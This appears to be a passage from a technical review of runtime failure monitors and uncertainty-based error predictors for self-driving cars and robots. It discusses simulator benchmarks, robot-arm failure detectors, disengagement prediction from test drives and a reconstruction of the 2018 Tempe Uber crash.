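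These tests count unfamiliar images rather than wrong labels, so Guérin and colleagues' objection applies. Adding a distance measure made Gogulapati's error predictor worse on familiar images, so it may be better to use distance for a separate alarm. If the plant's level sensor drifted until its readings no longer matched the inflow and pump settings, such an alarm could prompt the operator to check the sensor, even if the classifier reported high confidence and the error predictor flagged no error. The alarm would also go off during harmless changes, such as a maintenance routine missing from the training records.

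## Tests in simulators, where the warning has to come in time

A driving simulator calculates how the car moves after each steering command and draws the next camera image from the car's new position. The base model's outputs therefore affect its later inputs, which cannot happen when it runs on recorded images.

Simulator tests separate errors from failures. As Ghalan and colleagues' formula shows, one wrong steering command may do no harm, but small errors that persist can add up to a failure. A warning has to come early enough to prevent the crash, and a warning about a harmless error is a false alarm.

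Unfamiliar inputs do not always lead to failure. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass in the simulation. Many of these changes produced movements very unlike those in training, yet the pole often stayed upright. On average, the network performed well when the pole's mass changed but did worse as gravity increased.

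### Thresholds set from normal driving

An error predictor learns from examples of errors, but examples of crashes are hard to collect. Several monitors for self-driving cars don't need such examples. They compute a score for each camera image and raise an alarm when the score is higher than almost all scores from normal driving.

One of them, SelfOracle, comes from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). Its score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on images of normal driving. Engineers set the threshold in four steps:

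1. Drive in good conditions and compute the score for every image.
2. Fit a Gamma distribution to the scores. This is a skewed curve for quantities that are always positive.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate for normal driving, such as 1 per cent.
4. Set the threshold at the score that the fitted curve exceeds with that probability.

In one example, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average score is 15/392, or about 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and 0.065 for 1 per cent.

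A fitted curve also lets engineers set thresholds for false-alarm rates too low to measure in the driving they have recorded, but only if the curve is accurate for extreme scores. For SelfOracle's best-known type of autoencoder, a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent gave an actual rate of 4.6 per cent in familiar conditions, while a target of 1 per cent gave 0.2 per cent. The second threshold was higher than intended, so it probably missed some failures that a lower one would have caught.

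The same thresholds gave more false alarms in simulated rain, snow, fog and changing light. The first threshold had a false-alarm rate of 11.9 per cent and a recall of 77 per cent, while the second had a false-alarm rate of 5.2 per cent and a recall of 56 per cent. Only about 30 per cent of the alarms were right. These figures come from a strict test that counted an alarm as right only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

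SelfOracle uses only the camera image, so it cannot directly detect when the steering network itself is faulty. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) instead uses attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the steering angle. The influential pixels lie mostly along the edges of the lane in normal driving, but more of them may lie in the background shortly before a failure. ThirdEye turns each map into a single score, for example by measuring how much it differs from the previous map, and sets the threshold as SelfOracle does. Stocco and colleagues report that it predicted up to 98 per cent of more than 350 simulated failures, as much as three seconds ahead.

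### Ensembles and dropout on a simulated road

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both monitors with deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. The tests used the steering network that Bojarski and colleagues developed at NVIDIA and Udacity's simulator, with the car travelling at 30 mph. The networks were trained on more than 32,000 images of sunny conditions.

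The test contained 265 failures in which the car left the road. Some happened in extreme weather or darkness, and others in milder rain, fog or snow. The rest happened in sunshine, with steering networks that researchers had deliberately made faulty by changing how they were trained.

For ensembles and dropout, the score was the variance of the steering angles. Grewal and colleagues took the highest score in each short window of driving and fitted a Gamma distribution to the scores from sunny runs. They then checked whether the score exceeded the threshold one, two and three seconds before each failure. The table gives averages over the three kinds of failure and the three warning times, except in the last column.

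| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F₃ | Recall three seconds ahead in milder weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90 | 70% |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 79% | 96% | 92 | 79% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94 | 70% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76 | 63% |
| Dropout, 128 runs | 36% | 88% | 74 | 63% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75 | 62% |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66 | 62% |

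F₃ combines precision and recall, with much more weight on recall:

F₃ = 10 · precision · recall / (9 · precision + recall)

The paper multiplies the result by 100. A monitor with a recall of 90 per cent and a precision of 30 per cent scores 75, while one with the two values swapped scores only 32. This weighting makes sense if a missed failure is much worse than a false alarm, but it also lets a useless monitor get a fairly high score. If one window in five comes just before a failure, a monitor that raises an alarm in every window has a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of 20 per cent and an F₃ of 71. Dropout with 32 runs also scored 71 in extreme weather, with a precision of 22 per cent.

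Deep ensembles did clearly better than the other methods. Increasing the number of dropout runs from 32 to 128 did not help, and dropout's precision stayed below 40 per cent on average. SelfOracle did well in extreme weather, with an F₃ of 92, but scored only 57 on the faulty networks. The lower score is to be expected, because SelfOracle uses only the camera image and the weather was sunny in the runs with faulty networks.

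The results look better than an engineer should expect, because Grewal and colleagues tried many dropout rates, ensemble sizes and thresholds, then reported the settings that worked best on the test failures. An engineer has to choose the settings before the failures happen. This matters less for ensembles, which did well at every threshold tested, than for dropout, which got worse at strict ones.

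The simulations also came from earlier studies, and Grewal and colleagues appear to have run their own networks on the stored images. If so, they measured disagreement among networks that were not driving the car. In the sunny runs, several well-trained networks started to disagree shortly before a badly trained one left the road, perhaps because the car was already in an unusual position. This supports using an ensemble as an independent check, but it does not show that a faulty network's own uncertainty would reveal its faults.

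### What counted as a false alarm

If the monitor raises an alarm in heavy rain but the car stays on the road, an operator would call that a false alarm. It is unclear whether Grewal and colleagues counted it as one. They write in their method description that they measured false alarms in sunny simulations, but in their results they write that they measured precision "in anomalous conditions".

SelfOracle's results suggest that Grewal and colleagues did not count alarms raised in harmless bad weather, as the 2019 study did. Both studies used the same type of steering network and a threshold meant to give 1 per cent false alarms. SelfOracle's precision was 37 per cent in the 2019 study and averaged 72 per cent in Grewal and colleagues' test in extreme weather. The studies also used different windows and warning times, but the simplest explanation for much of the gap is that the later one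 left out these alarms.

If false alarms were counted only in sunny runs, a simple sensor for rain, snow, fog and darkness would have matched the 50-network ensemble in extreme weather, where the ensemble caught every failure without a false alarm. This part of the test could not show whether the ensemble did more than detect the weather. The runs with faulty networks are better evidence because the weather before a failure was the same as in normal driving. In those runs, ensembles had a recall of 92 to 95 per cent and almost no false alarms.

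*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar problem with turns. A driving network's heading often differed from an expert driver's in turns but rarely on straight roads, so the driving command alone, such as "turn left", predicted these differences with an AUROC of 0.795. Some monitors also seemed good at predicting them, possibly because they were detecting turns. A fairer test compares failures in turns with successful turns, and failures in rain with safe driving in equally heavy rain.

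### How many seconds are enough

At 30 mph, a car travels 13.4 metres in a second. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but not an emergency stop, it needs 22.5 metres to halt. With one second's warning, it would still be moving at about 19 mph when it reached the point of failure, even if it braked immediately. Two seconds' warning would leave the system about 0.3 seconds to react, and three seconds' warning would leave about 1.3. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator that found three seconds to be enough.

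The results for three seconds therefore matter most, particularly if a person has to take over. In extreme weather, every ensemble still caught all the failures three seconds ahead. In milder weather, recall for the 50-network ensemble fell from 100 per cent two seconds ahead to 70 per cent three seconds ahead. One likely reason is that extreme weather looks unfamiliar to the networks long before the car starts to drive badly, while in light rain they disagree only once it has started to do so.

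The 2019 study found little loss of performance even when predicting failures six seconds ahead, but it cautions against reading too much into this result. The simulated weather changed gradually over 60 seconds, so the images were already unusual long before each failure. There would be no such early sign if a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked van.

### The time and memory a monitor needs

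An alarm also arrives late if the computer takes too long to produce it. On an ordinary 16-thread processor, an ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and an ensemble of 50 took 17.7. Dropout took 13.6 milliseconds for 32 runs and 46.9 for 128, and SelfOracle took 12.8. All of these times are well under the 0.2 seconds between commands in Ghalan and colleagues' simulated car. ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as the ensembles, which is more than 0.25 seconds even if the comparison is with the fastest ensemble.

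The five-network ensemble was the fastest because its members ran in parallel and were far fewer than the dropout runs. It was also practical because each network takes up only 4.7 megabytes. An ensemble of fifty needed 1.37 gigabytes of memory while running, compared with 635 megabytes for dropout. Networks that drive in city traffic are much larger, so running even five of them could be difficult on a car's computer.

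### When the alarm controls the car

*AutoAgent0* (2026) tests alarms that affect the car, whereas the tests described above only counted them. It compares several ways of supervising the driving network SparseDriveV2 in city traffic in the CARLA simulator. The network scores many possible paths and follows the best one.

One of the supervisors, an uncertainty monitor, combined the entropy of the 32 highest path scores with the gap between the top two. Its designers set the threshold using 40 separate routes. After three high readings in a row, or about 0.15 seconds of simulated time, it signaled the car to slow down, and later to stop if the uncertainty persisted.

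The test had 80 pairs of routes, each with a familiar route and a version of it that added an unusual hazard. A route counted as a success if the car finished in time without a collision or other serious violation. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for violations.

| Supervision | Success, familiar routes | Success, unusual hazards | Average driving score |
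|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 52.5% | 66.7 |
| Safe-distance rules | 66.2% | 45.0% | 69.5 |
| Uncertainty monitor | 60.0% | 32.5% | 67.6 |
| AutoAgent0 | 82.5% | 85.0% | 80.7 |

With the uncertainty monitor, the car completed 74 of the 160 routes successfully, compared with 102 without supervision. The driving score hardly changed, so the monitor may have prevented some violations but left the car stuck on other routes. All six alternatives to AutoAgent0 lowered the success rate, and the uncertainty monitor lowered it most.

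The monitor also failed to raise an alarm when one was needed. In one encounter, animals crossed the road and the uncertainty never triggered a response. In another, with a pedestrian standing in the lane, the uncertainty rose above the threshold but not for three readings in a row, and the car hit the pedestrian. Waiting for several readings keeps the car from braking at every brief rise in uncertainty, and SelfOracle averages its scores over several images for the same reason, but an intermittent warning may never lead to any action.

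Even a lasting alarm did not always slow the car. The system used the slower path only if it scored higher than the network's original path on a separate measure of safety and progress. In the encounter with the animals, the safe-distance rules triggered a braking request, but the network's original path scored higher and the car kept going.

AutoAgent0 detects nearby objects with a separate system and checks each proposed path against them, rather than relying on the network's uncertainty. If no path is safe, it looks for another manoeuvre. In a test of the individual parts, checking paths and braking when necessary cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate fell from 63.4 to 60.0 per cent because the car often had no way to continue. The full system raised the success rate to 83.4 per cent, with 0.145 collisions per route. How well the car responds to an alarm therefore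 seems to matter about as much as the alarm.

These results are compatible with those of Grewal and colleagues. The monitor in CARLA used scores from a single run, without an ensemble, and the hazards included other road users who could appear suddenly. AutoAgent0's developers also built the monitors they compared it with, ran each route only once in this comparison, and chose the two encounters as illustrations. An ensemble might have warned about the pedestrian earlier, but it would have needed an equally good response to avoid leaving the car stuck.

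*Dual Stress* (2026) tested more directly whether alarms come in time, using a monitor for a conventional navigation controller. The researchers reran 85 simulated scenarios that had ended in a collision, this time braking fully from the moment of the alarm, which prevented 82 of the collisions. However, they had not yet tested braking at moments without an alarm. If braking at a random moment prevented nearly as many collisions, the timing of the alarms would have contributed little to this result.

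### Predicting the crash instead of the error

A monitor can also predict where the machine is going and check whether it will hit something. Lin and colleagues did this for two simulated racing cars. Their monitor uses the car's last five positions, speeds and headings to predict the next five, and raises an alarm if the predicted distance to an obstacle is too small. The adaptive conformal method described earlier adds a safety margin that depends on recent prediction errors.

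In unfamiliar conditions, the monitor also saves stretches of driving that it predicted badly, groups them by similar movement, and trains a new predictor for each group. It then uses the predictor that best fits the car's current movement. Keeping the old predictors is important because a retrained one got better at the difficult parts of the course but worse at the rest.

The table shows two of the unfamiliar conditions. In the first, a small car drove along a corridor with five of its 21 laser distance readings missing. In the second, a car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track met up to five.

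| Monitor | Missing readings, recall | Missing readings, precision | More vehicles, recall | More vehicles, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48% | 100% | 82% | 71% |
| With adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| With adaptive margin and learning | 94% | 76% | 98% | 59% |

When readings were missing, the margin alone hardly helped, and most of the improvement came from learning. Learning also made the average warning earlier, from 3.1 to 4.8 steps ahead, out of a possible five. With more vehicles, the margin alone caught nearly all the collisions, and learning slightly reduced the false alarms.

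However, the monitor needs data from the new conditions before it can learn, and in the test with missing readings, Lin and colleagues gave extra weight to runs that ended in a crash. Crashes in a simulator are harmless, but a monitor in a real car would have a recall of 56 per cent until it had collected enough examples. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the missing readings affected the steering network but not the monitor.

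*EvoEye* (2026) does this learning in simulation, before the car is on the road. Its monitor uses the internal signals of several driving modules to predict collisions within a set number of seconds. A search looks for simulated scenarios in which the monitor is wrong. The main difficulty is that such a search can keep finding versions of the same mistake and miss others.

Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, also search for failures, starting from simulations that ended safely. Their tool, Foresee, uses the recorded positions and speeds of all vehicles to find near misses, then reruns the seconds around each one with a small change, such as a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle. It found 38 per cent more failures than the same procedure using SelfOracle to choose the moments. In traffic, danger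 often depends on where other vehicles are heading, which may have little to do with how unusual the image looks. Foresee works on finished simulations, so it cannot warn a driver, but the failures it finds could be used to test monitors that do.

In plants and cities, the event to avoid is often a violated requirement rather than a collision. *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems* checks predictions against requirements written in a formal language. Repeated runs of the network give a range of values for each future moment. A requirement is "strongly" satisfied if every sequence of values within these ranges meets it, and "weakly" satisfied if at least one does.

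Suppose the level in the water plant's first tank must stay below 80 centimetres for the next ten minutes. If the highest prediction is 79 centimetres, with a 95 per cent range from 76 to 82, the requirement is satisfied weakly but not strongly. The monitor can also calculate the highest confidence level at which the whole range is below 80, which is about 49 per cent here. An operator may find that more useful than an alarm alone.

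In a simulated city with 390 requirements, checking 130,000 such predictions took about 281 seconds, or roughly 2 milliseconds each. The city's services also worked better than with two simpler methods.

### What a simulator can and cannot show

In a simulator, researchers can repeat the same encounter with and without a response to the alarm. They can't do this on a road, or with a recording, where a response would change nothing. The simulator also gives the exact moment of failure, so they can measure precisely how far ahead the alarm came.

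Simulator tests cannot show how often an alarm will be right in daily use, because the researchers decide how often things go wrong. Suppose a monitor checks one window per second and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent in normal driving, the target used for the ensemble results. It would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the car would otherwise leave the road once in 100 hours, there would be 360 false alarms for every failure, and fewer than 0.3 per cent of the alarms would be right even if the monitor caught every failure. A target of 0.001 per cent would mean one false alarm in about 28 hours, but a few sunny laps are too short to confirm such a low rate.

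Simulated time can also hide delays. In the tests of AutoAgent0, the car updated its plan 20 times per simulated second, but the driving network typically took about 0.4 seconds of real time to plan a path, and the simulator paused until it finished. A real car at 30 mph would travel more than 5 metres in that time, before any monitor had checked the result.

Simulated images are also simpler than those from a real camera. In the SelfOracle tests, heavy rain consisted of 10,000 computer-generated particles per second, with no dirty lens or glare from wet asphalt. A threshold fitted to such images would have to be refitted for a physical car, using real driving known to be normal.

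## Evidence from real robots, industrial plants and vehicles

Nearly all published evidence on error predictors in physical machines comes from trials. The best-documented trials took place in robot laboratories or used data from development cars, and none involved a predictor in everyday operation. Companies may run such predictors without publishing the results.

Khan and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of how common runtime monitoring is in research. Of its 186 studies, 37 (20 per cent) monitor a system while it runs, compared with 58 that rely on simulation or on software models of the machine. The 37 include detectors for faults and cyberattacks, which need not measure a neural network's uncertainty. Only nine studies appear in the survey's table under both runtime monitoring and uncertainty quantification, the combination closest to an error predictor. (The table lists 33 monitoring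 studies instead of 37, so the overlap could be slightly larger.)

These counts do not show how many systems are in use. Khan and colleagues place the uncertainty in 91 of 185 studies at "runtime", but this describes when the uncertainty arises, not where researchers tested the remedy. For example, one of the nine studies uses data from more than 5,000 simulated flights to predict unsafe drone flight up to 50 seconds in advance. The survey also draws mainly on software-engineering journals and conferences, so it leaves out much of the research on robots.

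### Robots that handle objects

*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which are networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as to close a drawer, and return movements for a robot arm. These models succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but in only 30 to 60 per cent at new tasks. A detector that had to learn each task separately would therefore not cover new tasks, where the models fail more often.

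The detector turns the values of the network's last inner layer into a single score. Its developers trained it on successful and failed attempts at some tasks and tested it on others. The table gives the average AUROC in simulation for the detector and three simpler scores. The first row covers only the two networks that build a movement from small pieces, as a language model builds a sentence from words, and give each piece a probability.

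| Score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability of any piece | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled movements | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distance from stored successes and failures | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Learned detector | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Single-run confidence is hard to beat for ordinary classifiers, but here it was not much better than guessing. One likely reason is that each probability applies to the next small movement rather than to success at the whole task. VGGT had a similar mismatch between its point-by-point confidence and its camera positions.

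The developers then tested a physical Franka arm on 13 tasks, including pressing a button and unfolding a cloth. They collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, 780 attempts in all, and repeatedly left three tasks out of the training data. On the tasks left out, no method had an AUROC above 0.64, which is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The learned detector still came first. Its developers suggest that the physical tasks were more varied, so the network's internal states were less alike across failures. In one of the simulations, by contrast, most failures involved the arm moving into strange positions. The developers ruled out sampling several movements on a real arm because ten samples made the networks 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

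The developers set the warning threshold with conformal prediction, using successful attempts at familiar tasks. This should have kept false alarms below a chosen rate, but on new tasks they exceeded it in three of the five tests, including the one on the physical arm. The developers attribute this to a difference between the scores on familiar and new tasks, which breaks the assumption behind the guarantee.

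A robot can fail in so many ways that collecting examples of each may be impractical. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore trained detectors only on successful runs. Their most consistent detector converts each observation (features of the camera images plus the robot's state) into a list of numbers. These numbers resemble random noise when the observation is familiar and tend to be larger when it is unfamiliar.

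Xu and colleagues tested the detectors on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. The best detector in each setting averaged about 74 per cent on the robot and 76 per cent in simulation.

The figure for the robot is less certain because it comes from 50 runs instead of 2,000. If half of them failed, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points. Xu and colleagues also picked the best detector in each setting after seeing the results, which inflates the average. A balanced accuracy of 74 per cent is also modest for a machine that rarely fails. If one run in 20 failed, a detector with a recall of 74 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 26 per cent would be right in only about 13 per cent of its alarms.

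The detectors performed worse when conditions changed. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula next to it in one task, and in the other they used a green towel, although the robot had trained only with white and grey ones. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, some detectors flagged most runs, including nearly all the successful ones. Setting new thresholds on successful runs in the changed conditions helped, which suggests that much of the problem was a boundary failure. However, the robot was often slow or jerky in these runs even when it completed the task, so some of the alarms counted as false may have reflected a real decline in performance.

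### From the simulator to the physical machine

In Xu and colleagues' simulations, thresholds from familiar conditions kept working after a virtual camera moved up by 10 centimetres. On the physical robot, a crumpled towel made such thresholds useless for some detectors. An engineer who had run only the simulations might have concluded that one set of thresholds was enough. The comparison is inexact because the tasks and the changes were different. In *SAFE*, the best AUROC on new tasks fell from an average of 0.78 in simulation to at most 0.64 on the physical arm, though that comparison is also inexact.

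A fairer comparison would use the same kind of machine and the same task in both settings. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) does this for self-driving cars, using a small physical car called the Donkey Car. It keeps the simulated and physical tests separate to examine whether results transfer from one to the other, whereas some earlier researchers fed simulated data to real hardware. A small car can leave the track many times without hurting anyone, and its camera has to handle real light and surfaces. But it is lighter and stops in a shorter distance than a full-sized car, so a monitor that warns early enough on a small track could warn too late on a road.

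Results may not carry over even from one simulator to another. Khan and colleagues cite a study in which identical driving tests gave different results in different simulators. Only 16 of the 186 studies in their survey (9 per cent) examine whether findings from design or simulation remain valid after deployment. The high recall of ensembles in Udacity's simulator is therefore a good reason to test them in a real car, but it can't be used to estimate how many failures they would catch there.

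### Stickers on used laptops

The Danish Technological Institute develops robots that refurbish laptops, which includes finding and removing stickers. A wrong detection can cause the robot to damage the laptop's surface or leave a sticker in place. *Assessing the Uncertainty and Robustness of the Laptop Refurbishing Software* (Lu, Ali and colleagues, 2024) tested six of the institute's detectors, which label objects as sticker, logo or background. The tests used 150 of the institute's images and 300 images from two image generators, with 20 Monte Carlo dropout runs per image and nine dropout rates between 0.1 and 0.5.

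The variation ratio stayed below 0.015 for every detector, image set and dropout rate. Four of the detectors were almost perfect on the institute's images and clearly less accurate on the generated ones, but their variation ratios barely reflected this difference.

This may be partly because Lu and colleagues calculated the variation ratio using only the runs in which the detector found the object. If the detector finds a sticker in 4 of the 20 runs and labels it "sticker" each time, the ratio is 0, even though it missed the sticker in the other 16. Counting those 16 as disagreement would give 0.8. For a robot that has to decide whether to scrape a surface, missed detections would probably be a more useful warning than disagreement about labels.

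Entropy and mutual information varied more, but low values did not always mean that a detector was accurate. On one set of generated images, the two versions of the RetinaNet detector had the lowest entropy and mutual information of the six detectors, but at dropout rates below 0.2 they were also the least accurate. Lu and colleagues recommend the newer version for low uncertainty and a different detector for high accuracy. The second recommendation matters more for predicting errors, because low uncertainty is useful there only when the output is right.

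These tests measured detections in images, not whether laptops were scratched or stickers were left behind. They computed the metrics but did not train an error predictor.

Evidence from industrial plants is just as indirect. Catak and colleagues used a water-plant recording made on real equipment during real attacks, but no operator received NIRVANA's warnings while the plant was running.

### Takeovers by test drivers

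Test drivers in cars intervene when something seems wrong, and their interventions provide labels that most other machines lack. Earlier research used a weaker signal, the difference between a driving model's manoeuvres and a human driver's. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) trained a driving model on recordings of human drivers, then trained a second model to predict this difference as a measure of how difficult a scene was for the first. A difference from the human driver is not necessarily a mistake, since there may be several safe ways to drive through a junction.

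In *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) trained a failure predictor on test-drive recordings of what happened before disengagements. A disengagement is a moment when the automated system gives up control or the driver takes it.

*Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* presents a related method that uses data from up to ten seconds before each disengagement. The method needs only the car's state and the number of objects the car has detected, so it works without access to any network's probabilities or inner layers. It is an error predictor in a broad sense, but it does not use uncertainty metrics.

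*Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* reports more than 2,600 disengagements in just over six months of test drives with BMW development cars. Its predictor learns which sequences of planned paths tend to end in a disengagement. It did more than 3 per cent better than the best existing method that used similarly compact data.

The IO+ news article *New early warning system for self-driving cars warns of overly complex situations* reports an accuracy of more than 85 per cent for Kuhn's work, with warnings up to seven seconds ahead. Seven seconds is more than twice the three seconds that seemed sufficient in the driving simulator, but it is the maximum warning time, not the typical one.

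Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how often a driver would get a false alarm. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) cites Comma AI's claim that its system had one disengagement per hour of driving in 2018. Suppose a predictor checks such a car every seven seconds, with a recall of 85 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent. It would make about 514 checks an hour and raise about 77 false alarms for each disengagement. BMW's cars may have had a quite different disengagement rate, and the proportion of false alarms would be even higher in a car reliable enough to sell.

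The labels are also unreliable. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) points out that a driver may take over simply because they do not trust the system. After a takeover, nobody can observe what the car would have done. A predictor trained on these examples learns when drivers intervene. If drivers are nervous in tunnels, it will give warnings in tunnels even if the car handles them well. A driver may also miss a real error, which is then recorded as successful driving. Engineers could check some labels by reconstructing the seconds after a takeover in a simulator, if the simulator is realistic enough.

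Training a predictor on data from a whole fleet increases the range of situations it can recognize. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2021) explains in a press release that storing the data centrally would let every car learn from every other car's disengagements, but also that the system can recognize only the kinds of situations it has encountered before. It may therefore become very good at warning about roadworks and still give no warning the first time a new type of sensor fault occurs.

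### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. It first labelled her a vehicle, and later also an unknown object and a bicyclist. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the label changed several times.

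Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions, which it normally used to predict where the object was going. It also treated unknown objects as stationary, and it could predict that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It therefore never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path, even though it tracked her until the impact. The system reported no sensor or software failures during the trip.

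A simple measure of instability might have drawn attention to the problem. For example, engineers could calculate the variation ratio over the last ten labels for each tracked object, as they do over ten dropout runs. Four "vehicle" labels, four "unknown" and two "bicycle" would give a ratio of 0.6. This needs no extra runs of the network, because the camera and other sensors supply a new input each time. It could reveal an error even when every label has high confidence.

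At 44 mph, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop, a distance it covers in roughly 2.5 seconds without braking. To prevent the crash, the measure would therefore have had to collect enough labels and cross its threshold within about three seconds of the first detection.

The car would also have needed a useful response to an instability alarm. Uber's software recognized 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but its designers had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave no alert when this delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. It might have applied the same delay to an instability alarm that produced many false positives.

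The fallback was the person in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. A loud early warning might have made her look up, depending on how many needless warnings she had already heard that evening.

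The crash cannot show that an instability measure works, because investigators examined these labels only after they knew how the trip had ended. Labels may also change repeatedly for distant signs, parked bicycles and pedestrians who stay on the pavement. If 200 such objects an hour triggered an alarm and the car handled all of them safely, those alarms would be useless. The label may also have changed for reasons other than a network's uncertainty. The software combined lidar (laser distance measurements), radar and cameras, and prioritized some sensors over others, so the label could have changed because a different sensor took precedence.

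Uber addressed the problem more directly by changing the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when a collision is unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own assessment of a crash its engineers had already studied in detail. To find out whether an instability alarm would add anything, the engineers would have to replay many hours of ordinary driving and count the false alarms.
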